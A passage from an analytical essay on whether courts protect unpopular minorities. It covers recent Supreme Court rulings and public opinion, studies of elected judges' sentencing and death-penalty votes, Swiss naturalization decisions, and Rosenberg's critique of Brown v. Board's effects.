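The justices struck the map down by six votes to three. They left Section 2 standing, but a violation now requires evidence supporting a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*. Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 so that voters could win by proving a discriminatory result, without proving intent. The Court therefore weakened a protection that elected politicians had written, much as it had in *Reese* in 1876. It also freed Louisiana's legislature to return to something like the map it had originally wanted. The public is close to evenly split on the decision, given the poll's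 margin of error of about three points.

*Barbara* is the best recent example for defenders of the Court. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of children born in the United States to mothers who were there unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or permanent resident. Neither the newborns nor most of the affected parents can vote, so they are the kind of group Ely wanted judges to protect. The Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment makes these children citizens. But most of the public agreed with the justices, several states were among the plaintiffs, and Congress had never endorsed the order.

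The margin was also thinner than the six-to-three result suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) reports that Kavanaugh rejected the order only because it violated a statute dating from 1940, which he thought Congress could change. Just five justices held that the Constitution itself protects the children. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* observes that one changed vote could jeopardize that protection.

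In *B.P.J.* the Court allowed states to exclude transgender girls and women from female sports teams. Kavanaugh wrote that federal education law lets schools define teams by biological sex (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes*). The ruling upholds policies in 27 states. It leaves open whether other states may let transgender girls play on girls' teams (Walsh 2026, *Education Week*), so for now their access depends on who wins state elections.

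In a smaller case that March, the Court sided with a therapist's right to speak over an elected legislature's attempt to protect a minority. Colorado had restricted therapists' attempts to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of patients under 18. The Court held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech according to viewpoint and that lower courts had not scrutinized it strictly enough. In these four cases, the Court never protected a minority against both elected officials and most of the public.

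### Why do the justices and the public agree so often?

Dahl argued that appointments keep the Court close to the majority, and the surveys support him in that appointments can move the Court. Barrett's appointment moved it from the position of the average American to that of the average Republican in about a year. Changes in the national mood can hardly account for so large a shift in so short a time. But this appointment moved the Court away from the public, and Barrett joined about a week before voters defeated the president who had chosen her.

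Appointments also don't explain some of the other results. Observers expected the Court to become more conservative after 2018, when Kavanaugh replaced Anthony Kennedy and the more conservative Roberts became the median justice, but the 2020 survey showed no shift. The only new justice from 2021 to mid-2026 was Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal who replaced another liberal. Yet the Court moved toward the public after 2022, and its agreement with majority opinion fell again in 2026.

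Strategic caution could explain some of this movement. Malhotra speculated to Wake Up To Politics that the justices had moderated after *Dobbs* to regain legitimacy. *Democratizing the Supreme Court* makes a similar claim about the term that ended in July 2020, when talk of reforming the Court was growing. Whittington thinks a threat to add justices, even if no one carries it out, may deter the Court from confronting a majority. The 2026 results fit this explanation less well. Marquette found approval of the Court below 50 percent from November 2025 onward, which should have made cautious justices more accommodating, but they issued a series of unpopular rulings.

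The voting rights cases are similarly ambiguous. In 2023 Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the three liberals in a ruling that led Alabama to redraw its map, and two Black Democrats won seats under the new one. Three years later both justices joined the majority in *Callais*. They may have been careful in the year after *Dobbs* and bolder later, or they may have changed course because the legal question was different. *Callais* raised the question of whether complying with the Voting Rights Act can justify drawing districts by race. For over thirty years the Court had assumed an answer to that question without deciding it.

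The justices also choose nearly all of their cases. They could vote exactly as they believe and still stay close to the public by refusing cases in which they expect to reach an unpopular result. Malhotra suspects that both the Court and the lawyers who bring cases choose cases this way. The surveys can't test this because they don't cover the cases the Court turned away. Case selection seems to be at most part of the explanation, because for much of its existence the Court had little control over which appeals it heard, and it usually upheld acts of Congress then too.

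Another possibility is that the same social influences shape judges and everyone else. Wake Up To Politics suggests this could explain why the Court backed transgender workers in 2020 and ruled against transgender minors in 2025, as the national mood became more conservative. But the two cases raised different issues, which weakens the example. Many Americans favor both protecting transgender people from discrimination and restricting their participation in sports, so the Court could have followed public opinion in both years even if the national mood hadn't changed.

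The gap between the Court and the public may also change because public opinion moves. The political scientist Joe Ura found that opinion temporarily shifts against the ideological direction of the Court's rulings, according to the Niskanen Center. If so, the gap may have widened after 2021 partly because people reacted against conservative rulings, and narrowed as the reaction faded. Appointments best explain the large shift in 2021. For the smaller swings since then, the surveys cannot show whether the cause was the Court's caution, its choice of cases, or a temporary reaction among voters. Asking people about a sample of the appeals the Court refuses would help distinguish these explanations.

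### Is this still the Court that Dahl described?

The political scientists Baumgardner and TerBeek (2022) argue in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* that the Court has not stayed close to the majority and that Dahl's view is no longer defensible. Dahl relied on frequent appointments, lasting coalitions and a Congress able to respond to the Court. Justices now serve much longer, and Baumgardner and TerBeek cite research on Congress's insecure majorities and declining capacity.

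The dates on which justices took their oaths show that appointments have slowed. After Charles Whittaker joined in March 1957, 25 new justices had arrived by June 2022, or one every 31 months, compared with Dahl's figure of 22. The average interval was 20 months until January 1972 and 38 months over the next fifty years. With nine seats, a 38-month interval implies an average tenure of 342 months, or twenty-eight and a half years. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* similarly finds that justices now serve over a decade longer than they did in the 1960s.

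At the slower rate of one appointment every 38 months, a president can expect about 1.3 appointments in a four-year term. If vacancies arrived at random, 28 percent of terms would have none, compared with about 11 percent at Dahl's rate. No new justice joined the Court in 4 of the 13 presidential terms between 1973 and 2025. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices, and Donald Trump appointed three in his first term. Whittington's figure of roughly two vacancies per term is an average over all of American history, so it overstates how closely recent elections have controlled the Court.

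Justices can also time their retirement so that a president they like chooses their successor, which makes it even harder for voters to change the Court's balance. The legal scholar Kermit Roosevelt warns in *Term Limits & Democratic Renewal* (2026) that life tenure could let a minority party capture the Court permanently.

A weaker Congress matters because Dahl's majorities usually overcame the Court by legislating again. In June 2026 the Court ruled against three sets of federal laws: limits on party spending coordinated with candidates, a ban on gun possession by users of illegal drugs, and protections against dismissal for the heads of independent agencies. All three dated from the 1970s or earlier, so Dahl's four-year rule would exclude them, and a Congress that struggles to pass new laws is unlikely to replace old ones. The Court ruled for Trump on agency heads and asylum restrictions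 but against him on tariffs and citizenship, so it was not simply serving the president. Harvard Law Today's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* (2026) described "a conservative Court that has also checked the Trump administration".

Dahl's idea of a dominant alliance now looks like the weakest part of his account, since it is hard to name one that has governed the country in recent decades. Whittington's data end in 2018, before conservatives gained their six-to-three majority, so they cannot show whether the rest of the account still holds. The surveys suggest that the public still has some influence on the Court, though it is weaker and less regular than Dahl expected.

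There is little sign so far that a looser tie to the majority has freed the justices to defend unpopular groups. Malhotra finds that when the Court has departed from public opinion since 2020, it has been more conservative and "never more liberal than the public". A conservative ruling can help a minority, such as a small religious group, but in *Callais* Black voters lost a protection that Congress had given them. Grossmann's *Are the Courts contributing to democratic backsliding?* (2026) reports Thomas Keck's finding that the Court has rarely helped to maintain democratic safeguards in threatening periods, and adds that its record under Roberts was mixed until recently.

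## Do judges who never face voters protect unpopular people better?

The Supreme Court's record cannot show what insulation from voters does, because there is no elected version of the Court to compare it with. The American states come closer to an experiment, since some appoint their judges and others elect them. Many combine the two by having the governor appoint judges who must later win a retention election, a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. About 87 percent of the roughly 10,000 state judges face voters at some point, according to a review of the research by Gordon (2024).

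The unpopular people in most of these studies are criminal defendants. In surveys from the 1990s, about 85 percent of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough on criminals. Defendants overlap with the racial and religious minorities that Stone's footnote described, but the groups are not the same.

Simple comparisons between states can mislead. Taylor (2022), in *Judicial Selection and Criminal Punishment*, found that states that re-elect trial judges were generally more punitive over a 38-year period than states without judicial elections. Part of the reason could be that voters in some states want both harsh sentences and elected judges. More convincing studies follow the same judges as an election approaches, or compare judges within one state.

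### Sentences before an election

In Pennsylvania, trial judges win their seats in partisan elections and face a retention vote every ten years. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) analyzed 22,095 sentences that 425 of these judges gave for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. About two thirds of the defendants were not white. For each sentence, they recorded how much of the judge's term had passed, from 0 just after one election to 1 on the day of the next. They controlled for the defendant's age, sex, race and plea, and for the range that state guidelines recommended based on the crime and the defendant's record. Their strictest test compared each judge's sentences only with the same judge's sentences at other times.

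Judges about to face voters gave sentences three to four months longer than judges who had just won. The median sentence was about twelve months, so the increase was 24 to 37 percent. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute 1,818 to 2,705 extra years in prison to approaching elections. The judges who had just won were starting ten-year terms and may already have been thinking about voters, so a judge with life tenure might be more lenient still.

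Huber and Gordon argue that elections affect these judges, even though incumbents rarely lose and voters know almost nothing about their work, because a judge can lose the job over one publicized case. They say the publicity is mostly about leniency. The news covers prisoners who commit another crime after an early release but usually not those who serve two years too many, and nearly all convicts complain about their sentences anyway. A cautious judge will therefore get tougher before an election even in a moderate district. Consistent with this, sentences rose most in liberal districts, where judges had previously been milder. Prosecutors' own campaigns are unlikely to explain the increase, because prosecutors serve four-year terms and judges in the same district face voters in different years.

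Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, interpret Pennsylvania's sentencing data differently. They argue that before an election, lenient judges become harsher and strict judges become milder, because each wants to correct a reputation. If so, an approaching election helps a defendant facing a strict judge. Under either interpretation, the election date affects the sentence, which is hard to defend when the crime is the same.

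The best confirmation comes from North Carolina, where trial judges move to a new location every six months. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023) shows that felony sentences there rise as elections approach, but only if the election is contested and the judge is sitting in the district whose voters will decide it. When the same judges hear cases elsewhere, their sentences do not change significantly. This pattern is hard to explain except as an attempt to please voters. In California, Gordon reports, other judges' average sentences rose by around 30 percent after campaigners announced an effort to recall one judge over a sentence many people thought too lenient.

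But sentences do not rise before judicial elections in every state. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, examined sentences for serious violent crimes in ten states. They confirmed the pattern in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, where earlier researchers had found it. They could rule it out in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky, and their results were inconclusive in Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, sentences did not rise before reappointment.

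Dippel and Poyker think competition explains the difference. Judicial candidates averaged 30 or more donors per race in the three states with a clear effect, compared with 26 in Georgia, 20 in Minnesota and 6 in Kentucky. Alabama averaged 32 donors but showed no clear effect, and ten states are too few to settle the matter. But it makes sense that a judge who expects no serious opposition would feel little pressure.

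The evidence that elections make judges more racially biased is weaker. Gordon describes a study of Kansas in which the extra punishment before elections fell entirely on Black defendants. That would be a strong argument against electing judges, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for it. But Dippel and Poyker found a stronger effect for minority defendants in Pennsylvania and a clearer one for white defendants in North Carolina, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in any state. It seems fair to say that elections can make judges harsher toward defendants in general, but not that they usually increase racial bias.

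### Death sentences

People sentenced to death are about as unpopular as anyone who comes before a court. Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* reports raw figures showing that high courts reversed 11 percent of death sentences in 15 states that elect their judges and 26 percent in seven states that appoint them.

*Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) made a more careful comparison, using 12,777 judges' votes in 2,078 appeals between 1980 and 2006. Death sentences go to a state's highest court automatically, so its judges can't avoid awkward cases the way the US Supreme Court can. The researchers distinguished four ways judges keep their seats: partisan elections, nonpartisan elections (where the ballot doesn't show candidates' parties), retention elections, and reappointment by a governor or legislature.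 They estimated public support for the death penalty in each state and year, and allowed for details of the crime such as the number of victims.

Where only a bare majority supported the death penalty, judges facing nonpartisan elections were 35 to 45 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence than judges facing partisan ones. This runs against the long-held view of lawyers' groups that partisan elections are the worst system for judicial independence. The lower figure comes from judges who served before and after their state changed systems, so it does not reflect differences in who becomes a judge. Canes-Wrone and colleagues suggest that a party label gives voters some information about a judge, whereas without one, all they know may come from an attack advertisement about a single case.

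The gap disappeared as support for the death penalty grew. Judges facing nonpartisan elections upheld about 80 percent of death sentences whatever the level of support, while judges facing partisan elections or reappointment became much more likely to uphold them as support rose. Voters could not remove the judges who needed reappointment, but the politicians who could remove them had to win elections. Nearly 90 percent of these judges' votes came from Virginia and South Carolina, so the result may not hold for reappointment everywhere.

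These patterns appeared only after 1986, when California voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues following a campaign against their death penalty votes. Judges had faced elections long before that, so the change seems to have come from interest groups learning to use individual rulings against them.

Every judge in the study faced some kind of reselection, so the results can't show how judges with life tenure would have voted. In every case, most of the state's residents supported the death penalty, so the results also can't show whether elections would make judges more merciful where most people opposed it.

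### When Swiss towns stopped voting on their neighbors

Switzerland provides a cleaner test of what happens when voters themselves make decisions about an unpopular group. After at least twelve years in the country, immigrants who want citizenship apply to the town where they live. In the early 1990s, citizens in about four out of five towns voted on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly and in a few towns by secret ballot.

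Hainmueller and Hangartner's earlier study of the secret ballots, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, found that an applicant's country of origin mattered more than language skills, integration or economic position. The share of "no" votes was about 40 percent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that these secret ballots were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so someone had to give a reason for the rejection, and voters in a secret ballot gave none. A 2004 ruling cast doubt on votes at assemblies too. Several cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, then required their towns to hand the decision to elected councils. About 600 towns switched.

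In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) followed about 1,400 towns from 1991 to 2009. Under popular votes, roughly 2 percent of eligible immigrants became citizens each year. Moving the decision to a council raised this by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60 percent. Estimated year by year, the increase was about 50 percent in the first year and more than 100 percent in later years.

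The timing makes other explanations unlikely. An application took three to five years to reach a vote, so people could not have rushed to apply in expectation of a friendlier decision. Naturalization rates in the towns that switched had not been rising unusually beforehand. The switch also did not affect naturalization through marriage to a Swiss citizen, which a federal office decides.

Naturalization rose most for the immigrants whom voters had treated worst. Hangartner and Hainmueller report increases of 75 percent for people from Yugoslavia, 68 percent for people from Turkey, 35 percent for Germans and 3 percent for Italians.

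The councillors were probably not much more tolerant than the people who elected them, since the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party won council seats roughly in line with its local vote. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that the main difference was legal. A council has to state its reasons for rejecting someone, and a court can overturn a rejection based on origin or religion. The switch from popular votes to councils had the largest effect where the People's Party was strongest and almost none where it was weakest. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, a high rate of successful appeals against a council was followed by a naturalization rate about 40 percent higher the next year. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, which suggests that councils cared about losing in court, not just about the trouble of an appeal. Where citizens still voted, successful appeals made no clear difference,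 though that comparison covers only 35 towns.

This is good evidence that courts can help an unpopular group, but the mechanism differs from the one Ely described. Elected politicians still made the decisions, but they treated immigrants better once they had to explain themselves to judges who could overrule them. A handful of towns used appointed commissions instead, which is the closest thing here to a test of unelected decision-makers. Their naturalization rate was about half a percentage point higher than under councils, but the uncertainty in the estimate was larger than the difference.

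### Whose views do insulated judges follow?

Judges who never face voters may still depend on politicians. Virginia judges don't campaign, but they need the legislature's approval to stay in office. Federal judges need nobody's approval after confirmation, so life tenure frees them from pressure by both voters and politicians. But a president still picks them, and tenure then lets them act on whatever views they bring.

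Those views affect how judges treat unpopular people. The economists Alma Cohen and Crystal Yang studied more than 500,000 federal defendants, according to the abstract in Daily Kos' *Economists Find 65 of Racial Bias in Federal Sentencing*. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, so the two parties' appointees should have received similar defendants. The gap between the sentences of Black defendants and those of similar defendants of other races was three months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic ones, so insulation from voters had not produced equal treatment. Essence quotes the researchers' finding that such differences grow substantially when judges have more discretion.

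Other evidence from the federal courts supports the same conclusion. Beim and Kastellec (2014), in *Judges differ substantially in their likelihood of granting relief*, examined over 1,400 death penalty decisions by three-judge panels and found large differences between judges, so a prisoner's chances depend partly on which judges hear the appeal. However, Light and Vachuska (2024), in *Does Racial Bias Explain the Black-White Sentencing Gap across U.S. Courts?*, found no sign that racial gaps in federal sentencing depend significantly on how prejudiced the surrounding area is. Life tenure might explain this by shielding judges from local opinion, but that is only a guess without elected judges to compare them with.

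Elected judges' own views still affect their decisions. *The Role of Judicial Political Affiliation in Criminal Sentencing Outcomes (2020)* reports that elected Republican judges in Ohio give longer prison terms than elected Democrats. In the death penalty study, Republican judges were about 11 percentage points more likely than Democrats to uphold a sentence, while facing reselection within two years added only about 3 points. A defendant might reasonably prefer a sympathetic judge facing an election to a hostile one with life tenure.

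The protective claim therefore depends heavily on who appoints the judges. The studies suggest that Doerfler and Moyn's condition, that insulated officials be less bigoted than the public, holds for some judges and not others. Insulation reliably removes one reason for judges to be harsh without giving them a reason to be fair, which may be why the Swiss requirement to give reviewable reasons worked so well.

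### The case for electing judges

Defenders of elections can fairly ask how anyone knows which sentences are right. Huber and Gordon concede that judges may be too harsh near an election or too lenient just after one. If the second is true, Gordon notes, more frequent elections would make sentences more consistent and closer to what they should be. Citizens also have some claim to a say in who becomes a judge, because judges have to use their own values where the law is vague and their rulings affect many people besides the parties. Critics say that lawyers' associations frequently dominate the commissions that often replace elections.

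Elections can also help defendants. North Carolina moved from statewide to local elections for its trial judges in 1996. In *The Electoral Connection in Court*, Boston and Silveira found some evidence that judges from liberal districts then became more lenient. A group that is unpopular across a state may have sympathetic neighbors, and a local election gives those neighbors some influence over the judge. But judges in conservative districts became harsher, according to Gordon, so the change did not help defendants there.

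Some minorities may even prefer elected courts. Gordon reports that states with elected judiciaries see more employment discrimination claims. One possible reason is that workers expect a better hearing from judges who need votes, because workers far outnumber employers. But the number of claims doesn't show who wins, and here too the states differ in other ways.

Gordon thinks the case against elections is strongest for trial courts, where most cases are routine and the main danger is bias against particular defendants. He finds elections easier to defend for state supreme courts, whose rulings settle unclear questions of law for everyone. This division makes sense for most legal questions, but it works badly for death row prisoners. State supreme courts hear their appeals, and the death penalty study found that judges' votes in those appeals depended on how the judges kept their seats.

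The American Bar Association's 2003 proposal would address this problem more directly by giving state judges a single long term, perhaps fifteen years, with no election or reappointment afterward. Judges would have no voters or politicians to please while in office, although a governor would still choose them.

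## When a court rules for a minority, does anything change?

Courts depend on others to carry out their rulings, so Rosenberg concludes in *The Hollow Hope* that they can "almost never" produce significant social reform. He reaffirmed that view in the third edition in 2023.

Rosenberg defines significant social reform as nationwide change that brings basic goods or liberties to large groups who lacked them. The definition covers voting, free speech and equal treatment as well as income, but a lawsuit that changes how one government agency works is too small to count. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a long reply to his critics, he stresses that the book is only about lawsuits with these large aims. He readily accepts that courts matter in other ways, for example by making manufacturers pay for unsafe products.

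The book compares two views. On the dynamic court view, judges can drive reform themselves. They don't need votes, they will hear people without political connections, and their rulings can educate the public and force politicians to deal with an issue. On the constrained court view, three obstacles nearly always stop them from doing so. Rosenberg sides with the second view, but lists conditions under which courts can succeed.

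### Three constraints, and four ways around the last one

One constraint is that the Constitution covers only some of what reformers want. It promises equal treatment but not a job, a home or health care. Lawyers for the poor tried to establish a constitutional right to public assistance. *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education* (Tushnet 2004) reports that they won many cases by showing that state welfare rules conflicted with federal statutes, but that the Supreme Court consistently rejected their constitutional arguments. Those victories rested on statutes, so they no longer helped after Congress replaced the welfare system in 1996.

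Rosenberg thinks reformers can overcome this constraint if enough precedent supports them. He treats having such precedent largely as luck, but the political scientist Lee Epstein (1991) points out in a review that civil rights lawyers had created the precedents for *Brown* themselves, through years of earlier cases.

Judges also depend on the other branches of government, which can retaliate. After federal courts ordered improvements in many prisons, Congress passed a law in 1996 that cut the fees prisoners' lawyers could recover and made such orders harder to get. Congress could not repeal the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but the law made it harder to enforce. Rosenberg says a reform needs substantial support from Congress and the executive branch to overcome this constraint.

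The last constraint is that courts lack the tools to design and carry out policies. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, despite a federal court order. President Eisenhower sent in the army, which stayed for the rest of the school year. In 1958 all nine Supreme Court justices signed an opinion insisting that the state obey. Faubus still won re-election in a landslide. By June 1963 only 69 of the 7,700 students in Little Rock's formerly white junior and senior high schools were Black, according to *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006).

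To overcome this constraint, a ruling needs some public support, or at least little opposition. It also needs at least one of four conditions:

1. Someone other than the court rewards people for complying, as Congress did when it offered money to schools.
2. Someone other than the court makes defiance costly, for instance by threatening to take that money away.
3. The market can supply what public institutions won't. Most hospitals never performed abortions after *Roe v. Wade* (1973), but private clinics opened to meet the demand.
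4. Officials who already want to act can use the ruling as cover. A school superintendent, say, can tell angry parents that a judge left no choice.

A court has to overcome all three constraints to bring about a reform, so it needs allies almost everywhere. This makes the theory somewhat hard to test, because a reform with that much support might well happen without a court.

### Ten years after *Brown*

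When the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in May 1954, seventeen states and the District of Columbia required or allowed it. The justices left the remedy to a second decision a year later, *Brown II*. The NAACP, the civil rights organization behind the lawsuits, was willing to wait if the Court set a deadline of September 1956, but the Southern states wanted no deadline. A lawyer for South Carolina told the justices that his state would not send white children to Black schools, and guessed that desegregation might not come until 2015 or 2045. The Court set no deadline and told the lower courts to have the children in the lawsuits admitted "with all deliberate speed".

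Rosenberg measured the result by the share of Black children who went to school with any white children. The table covers the eleven former Confederate states. It combines his figures with a survey by the Southern Regional Council and federal figures for 1970 that Macmillan reprints. Two of Rosenberg's figures come from a review in the magazine Chronicles.

| School year | Black children in school with white children | Count |
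|---|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 0.16% | Rosenberg |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% | Rosenberg |
| 1965 | 5.2% | Southern Regional Council |
| 1968–69 | 32% | Rosenberg |
| 1970–71 | 86% | Federal government |
| 1972–73 | Over 91% | Rosenberg |

The first figure was about 4,200 children across the South, some 3,300 of them in west Texas, according to TIME's *Education*. In December 1963 Southern School News (1963) counted 30,798, or 1.06 percent, which is close to Rosenberg's figure. Nearly ten years after the Court recognized their constitutional right to desegregated schooling, almost 99 out of every 100 Black children in the South still did not attend school with white children.

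Rosenberg blames resistance at every level. In 1956, 101 members of Congress signed a declaration that *Brown* had "no legal basis" and promised to use all lawful means to reverse it. Eisenhower never put his prestige behind the ruling. By 1957 Southern states had added at least 136 laws and constitutional amendments to preserve segregation, and many local judges were also committed to segregation. Two of the original lawsuits were still in court in 1963. People who challenged segregation also risked their lives. In the summer of 1964, attackers in Mississippi alone carried out 35 shootings, 65 bombings and 6 murders.

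The ruling had a much larger effect outside the South. In the District of Columbia, 97 percent of Black children were in school with white children by 1956–57. In the six border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, the share reached 50 percent a decade after *Brown*. Southern School News counted 314,571 Black children in classes with white children across the South, the border states and the District in 1963, so about 284,000 of them lived outside the South.

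These children count against Rosenberg's conclusion, which Tushnet quotes, that *Brown* had "virtually no direct effect" on ending discrimination. Some of their schools might have desegregated eventually anyway, but Congress had not yet threatened to withhold money from segregated schools. The border states fit Rosenberg's list of conditions for a ruling to bring change better, because opposition was weaker there and the ruling gave willing officials a reason to act.

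### What changed after 1964?

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the federal government to cut off money to programs that discriminated by race. This was a weak threat at first, because Southern schools received little federal money. Then the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 gave large sums to poor school districts. In 1963–64, federal money made up between 4.6 and 11.1 percent of school budgets, depending on the state. By 1971–72, it made up between 12 and 27.8 percent. Schools now had a reward for complying and a cost for refusing, the first two of Rosenberg's conditions.

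Desegregation sped up once federal officials began threatening to withhold the money. The share of Black children in school with white children was at most 5.5 percent in every Southern state in 1963–64, and at least 80 percent in every one by 1972–73. Rosenberg also gives some credit to Southern towns' hopes of attracting industry and to declining white support for segregation. He accepts that judges helped after Congress had given them the tools, but thinks the wording of their rulings was largely irrelevant.

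The yearly figures show convincingly that *Brown* alone did very little in the South, but not that Congress caused the later change, because the Supreme Court had also become tougher. In 1968 it told school boards to produce plans that would work "now", and in 1969 it abandoned "all deliberate speed". The share of Black children in mixed schools rose by 31 percentage points in the five years up to 1968–69, and by 54 points in the next two. Title VI had been law for more than four years when the larger rise began. Federal money and stricter court orders overlapped, so totals for the whole South can't separate their effects. Comparing individual school districts would be a better test.

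A 1993 study, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Segregation in U.S. Schools on Rise, Study Finds*, found that the major changes came in 1966–72. These changes were concentrated in the South, the only region to face serious federal enforcement. That fits Rosenberg's account, although federal judges also took part in the enforcement.

His measure is also generous, because it counts any Black child who shares a school with even one white pupil. In 1960 the South's total included 490 Black children at a Miami school with only eight white students. A stricter measure, from the federal figures, is the share of Black children in the South who attended schools where minorities made up less than half of the pupils. That share was only 39 percent in 1970, but it had been 18 percent in 1968, so it also rose rapidly at the end of the decade.

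### Did *Brown* work indirectly?

A ruling that officials ignore could still change politics. Perhaps *Brown* inspired the civil rights movement, which then pushed Congress to pass the 1964 act. Rosenberg writes that he originally planned to argue that courts have a lot of influence through indirect effects like this, but changed his mind because he could not find the evidence.

He looked for signs of influence on the press, Congress, white opinion and Black activists. As Tushnet summarizes the results, newspapers and magazines gave civil rights no lasting extra coverage after 1954. Coverage drifted upward and peaked during dramatic events such as the Montgomery bus boycott. Members of Congress rarely mentioned *Brown* when they debated the civil rights bills of 1957, 1960 and 1964. White Americans' views on race followed long-term trends, and they did not come to see civil rights as the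 country's most important problem until the summer of 1963.

Rosenberg also found little evidence that *Brown* inspired activists. Civil rights demonstrations did not increase much immediately after the ruling. The Montgomery boycott grew out of longstanding local complaints, and its organizers could copy boycotts that predated *Brown*. Protest organizers seldom mentioned the ruling when they explained their actions. Rosenberg gives more weight to the migration of Black Southerners to Northern cities, where they could vote, and to the Cold War, when American racism made it harder to win allies in Africa and elsewhere.

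Other scholars came to share some of these doubts. In the Wilson Center's *Brown v. Board*, the historian James Patterson describes a seemingly clear chain of causes from *Brown* to the sit-ins and then to the laws of 1964 and 1965, but says he became less certain of it the more he studied the period. In a 1994 article, the legal historian Michael Klarman found that scholars had generally assumed, without demonstrating it, that *Brown* contributed indirectly.

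Rosenberg goes further and argues that litigation can hurt a movement by using up money and talent it needs for politics. *Courting Disaster* (Rosenberg 2006) describes bitter disputes over fundraising and tactics between the NAACP and the groups that led the protests, and quotes Martin Luther King's complaint that paying for lawsuits imposed "intolerable hardships on the already overburdened". Rosenberg also thinks supporters may mistake a symbolic victory in court for real change and stop campaigning.

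This is plausible, but Rosenberg has less evidence for it than he has on schools. Nobody knows what the NAACP's donors would have done with their money otherwise. Most Black Southerners could not vote, so ordinary politics was not an easy alternative. He suggests that activists could have registered voters outside the South, or pressed national companies to stop discriminating there, but he cannot show that either would have worked better.

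### Which of Rosenberg's replies succeed?

Many critics think Rosenberg asks too much of courts. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?* (Dixon 2024) cites political scientist Malcolm Feeley's point that a change can matter even if it disappoints the people who fought for it. Rosenberg replies that he took his standard from the reformers. The NAACP sued to end school segregation throughout the country, not to help a few plaintiffs, and constitutional rights are supposed to apply everywhere at once.

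This reply works for the South, where 1.2 percent is a failure by almost any standard, but less well for the border states. It also doesn't settle whether courts protect minorities, because a ruling can protect a small group in one state without producing nationwide reform.

Epstein thinks civil rights was an excellent test, because scholars largely agreed that the Court had made a major difference there. But few other rulings have met such violent resistance, so the Court's failure in Mississippi does not show that a court would fail against milder opposition.

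Critics also complain that Rosenberg attacks a position nobody holds, since everyone knows that courts cannot change society alone. He answers that the NAACP relied almost entirely on litigation for years, and that Feeley himself counted 42 people in the book who had expressed faith in the power of courts. This reply is convincing because, although relying on lawsuits doesn't prove that someone expects them to work without help, reformers clearly expected more from *Brown* than they got. Critics who say that courts obviously need allies are also accepting much of his argument.

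A third group blames the Court's timidity in *Brown II*, arguing that a firm deadline would have left the South less room to resist. Rosenberg responds that little changed even in cases where the law was clear, including Little Rock and voting rights. The Justice Department filed 36 voting rights lawsuits covering 100 Southern counties, but Black registration in those counties rose only from about 5 percent in 1956 to 8.3 percent in 1963. In the first few months after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, more than 300,000 Black Southerners registered.

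He is probably right about 1955, given what South Carolina's lawyer had told the justices. But the voting example doesn't simply contrast courts with Congress, because the federal government brought the failed lawsuits to enforce laws that Congress had passed in 1957 and 1960. The 1965 act worked better because it let federal officials bypass the local officials who were turning Black voters away.

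Dixon raises a harder problem for Rosenberg. Research from other countries suggests that court orders are more likely to work when they include concrete deadlines and continuing supervision. The Little Rock opinion used strong language, which is not the same as setting deadlines or supervising compliance. Rosenberg's examples therefore don't show that how an order is designed doesn't matter, particularly after 1968, when federal officials were also putting pressure on schools.

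The political scientist Michael McCann, who studies how ordinary people use law in their struggles, raises the objection that Rosenberg answers least well. A ruling may change what people think they can achieve, and counts of news stories or speeches may not show it. Tushnet argues that civil rights leaders already knew segregation was wrong but needed some sign that they could win, and that *Brown* gave them one. Carter (1992), in *Do Courts Matter?*, also thinks Rosenberg neglects how much confidence the ruling gave reformers. King told the first mass meeting of the Montgomery boycott, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong."

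Rosenberg replies that critics cannot say an effect is impossible to measure and then assert that it was large. He is right to ask them for evidence, but he goes too far when he calls activists' occasional references to *Brown* trivial. When people explain why they did something, they often don't mention what made it seem possible. His tests make it unlikely that *Brown* transformed public opinion, but they can't rule out that it encouraged a fairly small number of activists who turned out to matter a great deal. Klarman, despite his earlier doubts, wrote that *Brown* "must have facilitated" protest because people are more likely to join a movement they think can succeed.

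Rosenberg also describes how segregation might have ended without *Brown*. The civil rights movement would still have pushed Congress to act in 1964. A Southern school district would then have faced a state law that required segregation and a federal law that took away its money for segregating. It would have sued, and the Supreme Court would have struck down the state law in a minor case, so even this account relies on a court. The account is believable, but it assumes that the movement would have grown just as strong without *Brown*, which his critics dispute.

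### Is it easier for a court to stop something?

Desegregating schools required thousands of officials to reassign pupils and run their schools differently. Blocking a new law usually requires less, because the government only has to refrain from enforcing it. Carter concludes that courts are "far more powerful as brakes than as engines". Rosenberg agrees that judges can delay change by striking down statutes, and thinks they are better able to obstruct progressive reforms than to advance them.

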